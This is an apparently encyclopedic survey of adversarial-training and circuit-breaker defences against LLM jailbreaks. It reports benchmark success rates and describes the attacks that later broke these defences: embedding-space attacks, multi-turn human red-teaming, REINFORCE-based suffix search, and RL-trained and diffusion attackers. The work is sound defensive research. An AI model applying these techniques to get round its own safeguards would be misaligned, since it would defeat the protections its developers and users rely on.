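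The practical saving is smaller than 700-fold because a graphics processor can evaluate many GCG candidates in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT used about 36 times fewer processor-hours than R2D2. The number of passes R2D2 needs also depends on its settings. Xhonneux and colleagues based their count on R2D2's published code, which runs 2,000 iterations with 32 attacks in each. With the 500 iterations of 8 attacks that Mazeika and colleagues describe, R2D2 would need about 10 million passes, roughly 45 times CAT's total.

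Even a 36-fold saving lets more researchers do this work. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with CAT, each in less than 17 minutes.

### What CAT and LAT resisted

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on 40 HarmBench requests. The last column covers 40 harmless requests written as commands, in the style of HarmBench.

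| Model (ASR in %) | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless commands answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

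CAT gave good protection against GCG on every model, although the training never included a suffix. Against PAIR, it helped Zephyr a great deal, Mistral a little and Phi-3-Mini not at all. The size of CAT's lead over R2D2 is uncertain, because the paper's text gives PAIR's success on R2D2 as 40% while its full results give 60%. The protection seems to come from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 62.5 points when they used a single attack step instead of ten.

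They also tried the simple adaptive attack that had jailbroken R2D2. It succeeded on every request against Phi-3-Mini and on none against the CAT and CAPO models they tested. However, they ran it with its published commands, so it wasn't adapted to CAT.

Sheshadri and colleagues used six attacks: plain requests, PAIR, GCG, AutoPrompt, prefilling, and GCG combined with many-shot jailbreaking. AutoPrompt is an older suffix optimiser. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with invented examples of compliance. For Llama 3, the study included a control with refusal training but no perturbations.

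| Attack (ASR in %) | Llama 3 8B | Refusal training only | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

Attack success fell from 48.8% to 6.8% for prefilling and from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG, but refusal training alone accounts for about 84% of each fall. The PAIR results are better evidence for LAT, because refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and only LAT brought the success rate below where it began. Yu and colleagues' refusal training hardly changed Llama 3's results, possibly because it only made refusals more likely, while this version also made harmful replies less likely.

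Training Llama 2 against attacks on its embeddings alone cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. R2D2 training cut them to 6.5% and 0.7%. When the training also attacked the hidden layers, the model matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of the paper's measures. On Llama 3, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

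These rates are less reliable than they look. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that in some cases most of the successes their judge counted may be false positives, and they still jailbroke the Llama 3 model by hand with an innocent-sounding pretext. Yu and colleagues later tested the released LAT version of Llama 3 with different judges, and PAIR succeeded on 20.7% of requests, compared with 29.9% for the original model. All these rates are also for one attack at a time, and the worst-case ASR, which *MIXAT* measured, is always at least as high.

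### Capability and over-refusal

LAT's reported performance losses were small. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. CAT's losses were larger in conversation, where MT-Bench scores out of 10 fell by 0.2 points on Llama 2 and 1.8 on Zephyr, with the other models in between.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that standard benchmarks can miss over-refusal because of the chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. Researchers usually run attacks with the template but MMLU without it, so a model can refuse nearly everything in chat and keep its MMLU score. R2D2, for instance, refused "Tell me a story" but told one when the request was phrased as a polite question. With the template, it refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. The CAT version of Zephyr did not do much better, refusing 217, although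 it answered almost all the harmless commands in the table above.

Fu and Wang found a much larger loss of answer quality on some models. They had a judge compare each model's answers to everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, and counted how often it preferred the tested model's answers. After CAT, this win rate fell from 91% to 16% for Mistral, from 77% to 37% for Vicuna and from 91% to 77% for Qwen. PAIR succeeded against their Mistral model 12.2% of the time, far less often than against the one in the table above. They used a newer version of Mistral and different settings, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a model that answers most instructions badly will also give an attacker fewer useful answers.

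Over-refusal after LAT depends heavily on the test. The released LAT version of Llama 3 answered 98% of the XSTest questions Yu and colleagues gave it. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their own LAT version of Llama 3 refused 38% of the requests in OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 10% before the training.

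### ReFAT: removing the refusal feature

CAT and LAT still need a search, although a short one. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and colleagues published in September 2024, replaces it with a subtraction. Earlier interpretability work had found that chat models rely on a single direction in their activations when they decide to refuse. Yu and colleagues estimate this refusal feature at each layer $l$ as a difference of averages,

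$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}h^{(l)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}h^{(l)}(x)$$

where $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$.

Yu and colleagues first checked whether real jailbreaks act on this feature. Successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written templates all shifted the activations roughly opposite to $r$, which made harmful requests look more like harmless ones. Restoring the feature to its usual value for harmful requests stopped most of these prompts from working. Attacks with very different text therefore seem to have much the same effect inside the model.

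In training, ReFAT removes the feature from a random share of the harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Harmless requests keep their activations intact. The feature moves as the weights change, so the program estimates it afresh every four steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The attack needs no backward pass at all. Yu and colleagues count 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT, and 2,566 forward and 6 backward for R2D2. In total passes ReFAT is about 1,000 times cheaper than R2D2. (The paper's figure of 1,700 matches the forward passes alone.)

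| Model (ASR in %) | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Refusal feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 53.3 |
| with R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 43.9 |
| with CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 36.5 |
| with LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 45.0 |
| with ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 85.6 |
| with R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 44.6 |
| with CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 67.2 |
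| with ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 21.1 |

ReFAT did better than R2D2 against GCG and much better against PAIR on both models, and it answered more of the XSTest questions. Its lead in the last column is weaker evidence of robustness because it was trained on that attack. ReFAT used the least compute, but CAT and LAT did better against GCG on Llama 3.

LAT's weak results in the last column fit those of a separate experiment. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, removed the refusal direction from three versions of Llama 2. The version trained on perturbed embeddings still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the ordinary chat model and 17% for an untargeted LAT version. LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which made it easier to remove.

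ReFAT's failures mostly involved a shift in language. Some GCG suffixes still worked by steering the answer into Italian or heavy slang, which was very different from the standard English prompts that Yu and colleagues had used to estimate the refusal feature.

### Does resistance to vectors carry over to prompts?

An attack optimised freely in embedding space often stops working when each embedding is swapped for the nearest real token, which *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls the projection gap. CAT's perturbations also stay close to the original request, without adding a suffix or rewording it. Any resistance to GCG or PAIR is therefore a side effect of CAT's min-max objective, which doesn't require it.

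The tables above show that the side effect exists and is more reliable against suffixes than against rewording. Xhonneux and colleagues also compared several Gemma models and found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. They suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, could stand in for GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four data points, and the comparison doesn't include PAIR.

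There was no theory of why it should work until Fu and Wang offered one in April 2026. They study a simplified transformer that reads $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to another. An attacker may move the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$, and the training perturbs embeddings by up to $\epsilon$. They prove that the expected error under attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

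where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, so training on perturbed embeddings should protect against altered inputs.

The proof assumes that inputs are continuous and that the embedding is a linear function of them, so a small change to the input always makes a small change to the embedding. The question is harder for language models because rewording a request is neither a small nor a continuous change, and the proof doesn't cover this case. A lower bound on the permitted error also doesn't prove that the actual error falls.

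Fu and Wang tested the theory by adding a penalty that keeps the singular values close together. On Vicuna, the penalty raised the win rate from 37% to 65% but also raised PAIR's success rate from 7.8% to 16%. On Llama 3.1, it worsened the trade-off, lowering the win rate from 46% to 30% with little change in robustness.

Yu and colleagues' measurements suggest a different explanation. If successful jailbreak prompts all weaken the same internal signal, training a model to refuse without that signal prepares it for prompts it has never seen. This would also explain the failures in other languages, where the signal may differ from the one removed during training.

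### Target-free latent training

Chen and colleagues argue that these methods train models against too few kinds of failure. Targeted LAT always pushes towards a fixed harmful answer, and removing the refusal feature mostly produces direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also elicit harmful content as role-play, as code or in another language.

Their method names no harmful answer. It adds one of 64 directions $v_k$ to the activations at layer 10 and measures the average change $c_k$ that this causes at layer 20, over a batch of eight harmful requests. It then adjusts the directions for ten steps to maximise the nuclear norm, or sum of singular values, of the matrix of changes:

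$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}}\;\big\|\,[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]\,\big\|_*\qquad\text{with }\|v_k\|_2=1$$

This number is large when each direction changes the model's behaviour strongly and similarly across requests, and when different directions have different effects. It doesn't measure harm, but a model that normally refuses can change most by not refusing. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 72% after two adjustments. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests under these directions, with a KL penalty to preserve its answers to harmless ones.

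Chen and colleagues report average StrongREJECT scores, which measure how far a reply complies with a harmful request, rather than success rates. Lower scores are better. The table gives their results for Llama 3, with CodeChameleon as an example of attacks that disguise requests as code.

| Training | GCG | TAP | Other languages | CodeChameleon | OR-Bench refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
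| None | 29.8 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| ReFAT | 5.7 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 29.9 |
| Target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

The CodeChameleon column is the best evidence for their argument. Targeted LAT and ReFAT barely lowered the CodeChameleon score on this model or on the Qwen and Mistral models in the same study, while target-free training reduced it by more than 60% on all three. The results for other languages support the argument less, because the older methods already gave most of the protection there without training for it.

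The new method also scores better on over-refusal with Llama 3 and Qwen, though not with Mistral. Its training data included 1,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench, separate from the test questions but of the same kind, so it may do less well on other kinds of harmless requests.

To test whether variety was responsible, Chen and colleagues compared training on all 512 directions with training on the 64 least similar to each other. Both made the model equally robust, and more robust than training on a single targeted direction, so the remaining directions added little. However, they didn't test 64 similar directions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of using more than one direction.

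Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a vector explores only straight lines near the model's normal activations. They expect real jailbreaks to follow more complicated paths, which no finite set of vectors would fully cover.

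## Circuit breakers: a robust model retested by stronger attackers

R2D2, CAT and LAT all train a model while something attacks it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that trains without an attack. They presented it as an alternative to adversarial training, which in their view often fails against attacks it did not train on. Their best-known model, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to resist jailbreaks, soon became a standard hard target for new attacks because its weights are public and GCG almost never worked on it. Between July 2024 and June 2026, attacks on models with circuit breakers succeeded from 2% to 100% of the time, depending mostly on who attacked and how.

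### Rerouting harmful representations

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful answers, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Zou and colleagues argue that these states are the same whichever attack leads to them. A defender who disrupts them would therefore need examples of harmful output, but not of the many inputs that might produce it. The 'circuit breakers' are named after the electrical device because the training is supposed to interrupt the model once it starts on a harmful answer.

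The technique, representation rerouting, uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers that Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They removed examples whose wording was too close to a HarmBench request. The retain set contains UltraChat conversations, XSTest questions and, for Llama 3, some refusals, all of which the model should handle as before.

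Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, and a model that is about to refuse isn't in the state that the training should disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from its circuit breaker set and kept the harmful answers, so that the model processes harmful text without a request to refuse.

Training compares two copies of the model, the frozen original $\mathcal{M}$ and the copy that learns, $\mathcal{M}_{cb}$. For a harmful example $x_s$ and a retained example $x_r$, the two losses are

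$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_s),\,\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_s)\big)\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\big\|\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_r)-\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

where $\mathrm{rep}$ stands for the activations at layers 10 and 20. The cosine is 1 when the two copies' activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing the rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so the loss stops pushing once the activations reach a right angle. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the activations for everything else where they were.

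At step $t$ of $T$, the program minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. For Llama 3, $\alpha$ is 10 and $T$ is 150, with 16 examples per step. The run takes 20 minutes on one A100, whereas R2D2's run took 128 processor-hours.

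Neither loss specifies what the model should write in place of a harmful answer, and the model often writes gibberish. Zou and colleagues also gave the model the opening of a harmful answer and examined its activations. From layer 10 onwards, the activations diverged from the original model's while the model was still reading the opening.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the model on HarmBench requests. They also reported results for Cygnet, a second version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Gray Swan AI, the company where several of the researchers worked, kept Cygnet's weights private.

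| Test (ASR in %) | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| TAP, transferred from another model | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Requests in other languages | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Prefilled opening of the answer | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0 |
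| Embedding-space attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Steering the activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Prefilling, the embedding-space attack and steering account for much of the fall from 38.1% to 3.8%. Together they contribute two thirds of the original model's average, and all three need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. On the table's other seven rows, the average falls from 17.8% to 2.4%, which is still a large improvement.

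The model lost very little general ability. Its MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a set of standard exams from 68.8 to 68.3. Over-refusal rose more noticeably. On 500 harmless requests from real chat logs, the refusal rate went from 2.2% to 6.2%, or from 11 requests to 31. (XSTest would be a poor check here, because its questions were in the retain set.)

On a Mistral 7B chat model, circuit breakers also reduced the average attack success rate over the same ten rows to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests against the Mistral version and 59.9% against R2D2. R2D2 was slightly more robust to GCG, the attack it had trained on, which succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 11.2% against the Mistral version.

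The paper suggests that the protection might have limits. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues split the harmful training data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Robustness depended largely on how close the training category was to the test category, and training on cybercrime carried over to other topics less well than training on broader categories. The method therefore needs examples of the relevant kinds of harm, even though it may not need examples of attacks. Zou and colleagues also limited their claim to single-turn conversations.

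### A weak first test

The embedding-space result soon drew suspicion. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, pointed out that in other areas of machine learning, gradient attacks with no limit on how far they change the input should succeed every time. A rate of 9.6% therefore suggested that the search had gone wrong. (Schwinn had also worked on CAT, a rival defence.)

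They reran the published test with three changes and did no further tuning:

1. The original optimiser was very sensitive to the size of its steps, so they switched to one that uses only the sign of each gradient.
2. The original attack started from a row of meaningless "x" tokens. They started from a meaningful instruction.
3. They sampled a reply after every five steps, 20 per request, and counted the request as broken if any of the 20 was harmful.

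The first two changes required no extra computation and raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 9.6% to 51.7%. The third raised it to 100%. The rates for the Mistral version were 15.7%, 57.2% and 100%.

The second change reveals a fault in the first test. Before this change, the attack often met its objective of making the model produce the target opening. But the model then kept writing "x" after "x", as in the input, and the judge correctly scored the reply as harmless. The low score was therefore at least partly due to the attack's starting point.

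Scoring 20 replies makes the test stricter for the defender, so the 100% and the 9.6% don't measure quite the same thing, but it's a reasonable standard for an attacker who can try again. Judge errors don't explain the result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the replies marked as harmful and found one mistake, on a request where other replies were in fact harmful.

The same protocol also scored 100% on Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, none of which has circuit breakers. The retest therefore refutes a claim of robustness to embedding-space attacks, but it gives no reason to think circuit breakers are worse than other defences, because every model tested failed. The intermediate 51.7% might have been more informative, but Schwinn and Geisler give no matching figure for the other models. They recommend the attack as a sanity check to catch evaluations that report implausibly high robustness.

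### Human testers with several turns

The next retest used ordinary conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), Li, Han and colleagues had professional red-teamers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The testers tried 240 HarmBench requests through a chat interface, without access to weights or output probabilities. Up to three people attempted each request, each starting afresh with a 30-minute limit. Up to two reviewers then checked each apparent success, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had to agree with them.

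For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, with HarmBench's default settings. In the table, a request counts as broken if any of the six worked. DERTA is a defence that trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Human testers (ASR in %) | Any of six automated attacks (ASR in %) | Average minutes per human success |
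|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0 (Zou and colleagues' own tests) | 16.5 |

Human testers broke the circuit-breaker model about six times as often as all the automated attacks together, but it was still the hardest of the four models for them to break. Cygnet had looked almost unbreakable in automated tests, yet human testers broke it more often than the simpler circuit-breaker model. The two columns for Cygnet come from different experiments, possibly with different system prompts, so the gap between them is less exact than it looks. But the human success rate of 70.4% represents 169 successes out of 240, and a difference in system prompt seems unlikely to account for many of those.

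As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the human and automated attacks differed in several ways. The human testers could converse with the model over several turns, choose among temperature settings, and send unlimited queries within their half hour. Over 91% of their successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, while the automated attacks all used a single turn. Because the study had no group of human testers limited to one turn, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from human skill and how much from conversation. The result falls mostly outside what Zou and colleagues had claimed, since they wrote only about single turns, but it matters for anyone who deploys such a model as a chatbot, because chatbots hold multi-turn conversations.

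Several testers found that particular words made the circuit-breaker model produce gibberish, and that they could make progress by avoiding those words. This suggests that the training had tied the interruption partly to vocabulary, although the method aims at something more abstract. One tester said that the model was not terribly difficult to beat in the usual sense, and that the gibberish made normal conversation impossible.

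These comments also suggest that the measured rate of 6.2% on single requests understates the loss of usefulness. After one burst of gibberish, the conversation could not be recovered, and the testers had to restart or go back to an earlier point. A tester who had worked on all the defences wrote that the defences were too safe and that, as a user, they would look for something else.

### Changing what GCG optimises

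Automated attacks on text were slower to improve. A typical attempt was *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which describes a generator that produces GCG-style suffixes in bulk. The paper applied the published circuit-breaker training to Llama 2 7B Chat and attacked the resulting model. The generator failed on all 100 requests in the paper's test set and succeeded on 10 of the 520 (2%) in the full AdvBench list. The paper suggests that the successful suffixes put the model into internal states that the circuit-breaker training had not covered.

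A larger gain came from changing the attack's objective. GCG optimizes only for the probability that the model starts its response with a fixed, agreeable opening. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a case where GCG found a suffix that gave this opening a probability above 60% on Gemma, a Google model, but the model then finished the sentence harmlessly. They call such an objective inconsistent, because a better score doesn't always mean a stronger attack.

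The problem is acute for circuit breakers, which are supposed to act after a harmful answer has begun. A model can agree to the opening and break down in the next line, and GCG has no way to notice. Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed opening with a judge's verdict on what the model actually writes:

$$\tilde{x}^*=\underset{\tilde{x}}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\big[R(y,\tilde{x})\big]$$

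Here $y$ is a reply to the altered prompt $\tilde{x}$, and the reward $R$ is the judge's harmfulness score between 0 and 1. If the judge is well calibrated, this expectation is the probability of a harmful reply.

Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, since it runs over every possible reply. The attack estimates its gradient from a handful of replies $y_1,\dots,y_K$ with REINFORCE, a standard rule from reinforcement learning:

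$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[R(y_i,\tilde{x})-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j,\tilde{x})\Big]\,\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\log P_\theta(y_i\mid\tilde{x})$$

The bracket is positive for a reply more harmful than the others, and the search then changes the prompt to make that reply more likely and less harmful ones less likely. At the start, almost every sampled reply is a refusal, which would give the search no useful signal. Geisler and colleagues therefore always include a seed reply in the sample, such as the old agreeable opening. Once the model has produced a harmful reply, they keep that in the sample too.

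With the rest of GCG's settings unchanged, success on HarmBench's 200 standard requests rose from 35% to 73% against ordinary Llama 3 8B and from 2% to 23% against the circuit-breaker version. The paper's abstract gives 50% for circuit breakers, but that figure isn't comparable with the original 2%. It covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against ordinary Llama 3, and the attack on the circuit-breaker version used the harmful replies from those successes as seeds.

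Even the 23% calls for some caution, because HarmBench's judge both guided the search and scored the final replies. Mazeika and colleagues had trained two judges to try to avoid this overlap. Geisler and colleagues also note that the circuit-breaker model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the replies counted as harmful were probably of limited use to an attacker. Like GCG, the attack also requires the model's weights.

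### The case for adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which hide instructions in material a model reads for its user. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Using attacks tailored to each defence, Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, and 100% against circuit breakers.

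Their argument starts from computer security, where researchers consider a defence secure if it survives an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. Papers on language models had mostly used stored jailbreak prompts, or had run standard attacks such as GCG without adapting them to the defence. A defender can test against those attacks while building the defence and adjust it until they fail. Low success rates then reflect the defender's adjustments and are weak evidence of what an attacker could do in response.

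Zou and colleagues trained the circuit-breaker model without attack prompts, but they chose the training settings by checking the model against stored attacks from HarmBench's validation set. The final test used different requests but still used standard attacks, and the settings may have worked better against those than against attacks in general.

To attack circuit breakers, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a language model without safety training that was also given the methodology section of the circuit-breaker paper. Each session had up to five rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote a prompt and received the target's reply and a score, then reasoned about both to write the next prompt. Only the best score in a session counted. Training ran 32 sessions for each request and updated the attacker's weights to favour what worked. The score combined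 the HarmBench judge's verdict with how likely the target was to produce a chosen harmful text, so the attacker needed the target's output probabilities but not its weights. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

Their explanation for the failure of circuit breakers is less convincing. They group the method with defences that train on existing attacks, and conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. But the circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, not jailbreaks. A gap in the set's coverage seems a more likely cause. The training reroutes the internal states that its examples produce, and a good enough search reaches harmful output through states the examples missed. The suffixes from *AmpleGCG-Plus*, the testers' choice of vocabulary and the experiment with categories of harm are all consistent with this, though none proves it.

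Nasr and colleagues also compared an automated search with human contestants on a selected subset of scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the contestants as a group succeeded on all of them. The scenarios were prompt injections and didn't involve circuit breakers, so the result supports Li and colleagues' finding only indirectly. The human score is also collective, from a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prize money.

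The 100% result shows that a strong attacker beats circuit breakers every time, but not whether an attacker with ordinary resources could. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether a defence can be broken at all, and deliberately ignored the resources needed to break it. They assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they built theirs on a closed model that other researchers can't use.

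### A trained attacker against a model with a detector

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tried to build an efficient attack that others could reuse. Their method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains a diffusion language model as the attacker. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and gradually fills them in, using the text on both sides of each blank.

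The attacker writes many short prompts for each harmful request, and the StrongREJECT judge scores the target's answers. The program then pairs prompts that drew harmful answers with prompts that didn't, and trains the attacker to prefer the successful ones. The improved attacker writes new prompts and the cycle repeats. The method needs only the target's text responses.

Limbach and colleagues trained the attacker on 60 requests from JailbreakBench, another list of harmful behaviours, and held back 40. Every attack in the table had 512 attempts per request. Inpainting uses the same diffusion model without this training, and Jailbreak-R1 is an earlier attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The detector, PolyGuard, checks both the prompt and the answer and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if it finds harm.

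| Target (ASR in %) | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO | IHO, 40 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33 | 73 | 72 | 58 | 73 | 80 |
| with circuit breakers | 5 | 5 | 13 | 32 | 62 | 72 |
| with circuit breakers and detector | 7 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 35 | 57 |
| with LAT | 5 | 0 | 22 | 17 | 55 | 45 |
| with CAT | 15 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 57 | 53 |

IHO does no better than Best-of-N, which here draws random variations of a prompt, on ordinary Llama 3, but it does much better on the robust models. Circuit breakers reduce the success rate of Best-of-N from 73% to 5%, but that of IHO only from 73% to 62%, or about seven fewer successes in 60 requests. GCG, which needs access to the weights, had no successes on the circuit-breaker model with the same number of attempts.

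The detector helped more than the circuit breakers did. Adding it took IHO from 62% to 35% on the training requests and from 72% to 57% on the new ones. But it didn't stop the attack, and IHO needed no changes to handle the detector because the attacker learns from whatever text comes back. Nasr and colleagues had similarly found that prompt-injection detectors were easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attackers, but wouldn't reliably stop a determined one.

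The ranking of defences also changed. Li and colleagues' human testers had found circuit breakers much harder to break than LAT. For IHO, LAT was slightly harder to break than circuit breakers on the training requests and considerably harder on the new ones. The two experiments used different requests and numbers of attempts, but they show no sign of a single robustness ranking that holds for every attacker.

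These success rates probably overstate the harm. IHO can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, and one mistake in 512 attempts is enough for a request to count as a success. Limbach and colleagues had one person reread a sample of the replies marked as harmful, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. From this they estimate that automated judges can overstate success rates by up to 213%, which would make the measured rate about three times the true one. Correcting for this lowered the circuit-breaker result more than the others. Even after the correction, IHO did clearly better than the untrained diffusion model, so training had improved more than its ability to exploit the judge's mistakes.

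### What the defenders can reply

Zou and colleagues had objected to the embedding-space attack before the first retest used it. Their results table labels the attack, which needs the model's weights, "unrealistically strong". Schwinn and Geisler accept this for commercial models and say that the attack matters mainly for models with open weights. The objection also applies, at least in part, to Geisler and colleagues' attack, which produces real text but needs the weights to find it. It doesn't apply to the later retests, in which the human testers and IHO had access only to the model's replies.

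A more modest argument for circuit breakers is that they make attacks slower and harder, which is useful even if a determined attacker eventually succeeds. The results give this some support. An attacker using an off-the-shelf method such as PAIR or Best-of-N would have had little success against the circuit-breaker model, even with 512 attempts. Professional red-teamers failed on almost half of their requests within the time limit, and their successes took about 14 minutes each. That is a good result for 20 minutes of training and a small loss on benchmarks.

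It is less clear how long the advantage lasts, because an attack can quickly become easier once somebody has developed it. Limbach and colleagues have published their code and trained attackers. An attacker trained on 60 requests worked at least as well on 40 others, and attackers trained on one robust model also worked on other robust models, so the next user needn't repeat the training. Li and colleagues released 537 of their testers' successful conversations, leaving out the most sensitive ones. They also point out that a real attacker usually wants answers to a few requests rather than 240, and can spend more than half an hour on each.

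Nasr and colleagues don't dismiss defences that work by making attacks require more computation. Much of cryptography is secure only because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. But they think a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't deserve to be called secure.

Forcing attackers to make more attempts helps a defender most when the defender can see those attempts. While Limbach and colleagues were preparing their experiments, OpenAI suspended their account, even though they had a research grant for red-teaming. They turned to GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed detector. The attacker they trained against it succeeded on 85% of requests within 128 attempts per request. A company that hosts a model with circuit breakers can watch for hundreds of failed attempts and cut the user off, but people can download the circuit-breaker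 version of Llama 3 and make those attempts in private.

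## MixAT and DAT: training against a wider range of prompts

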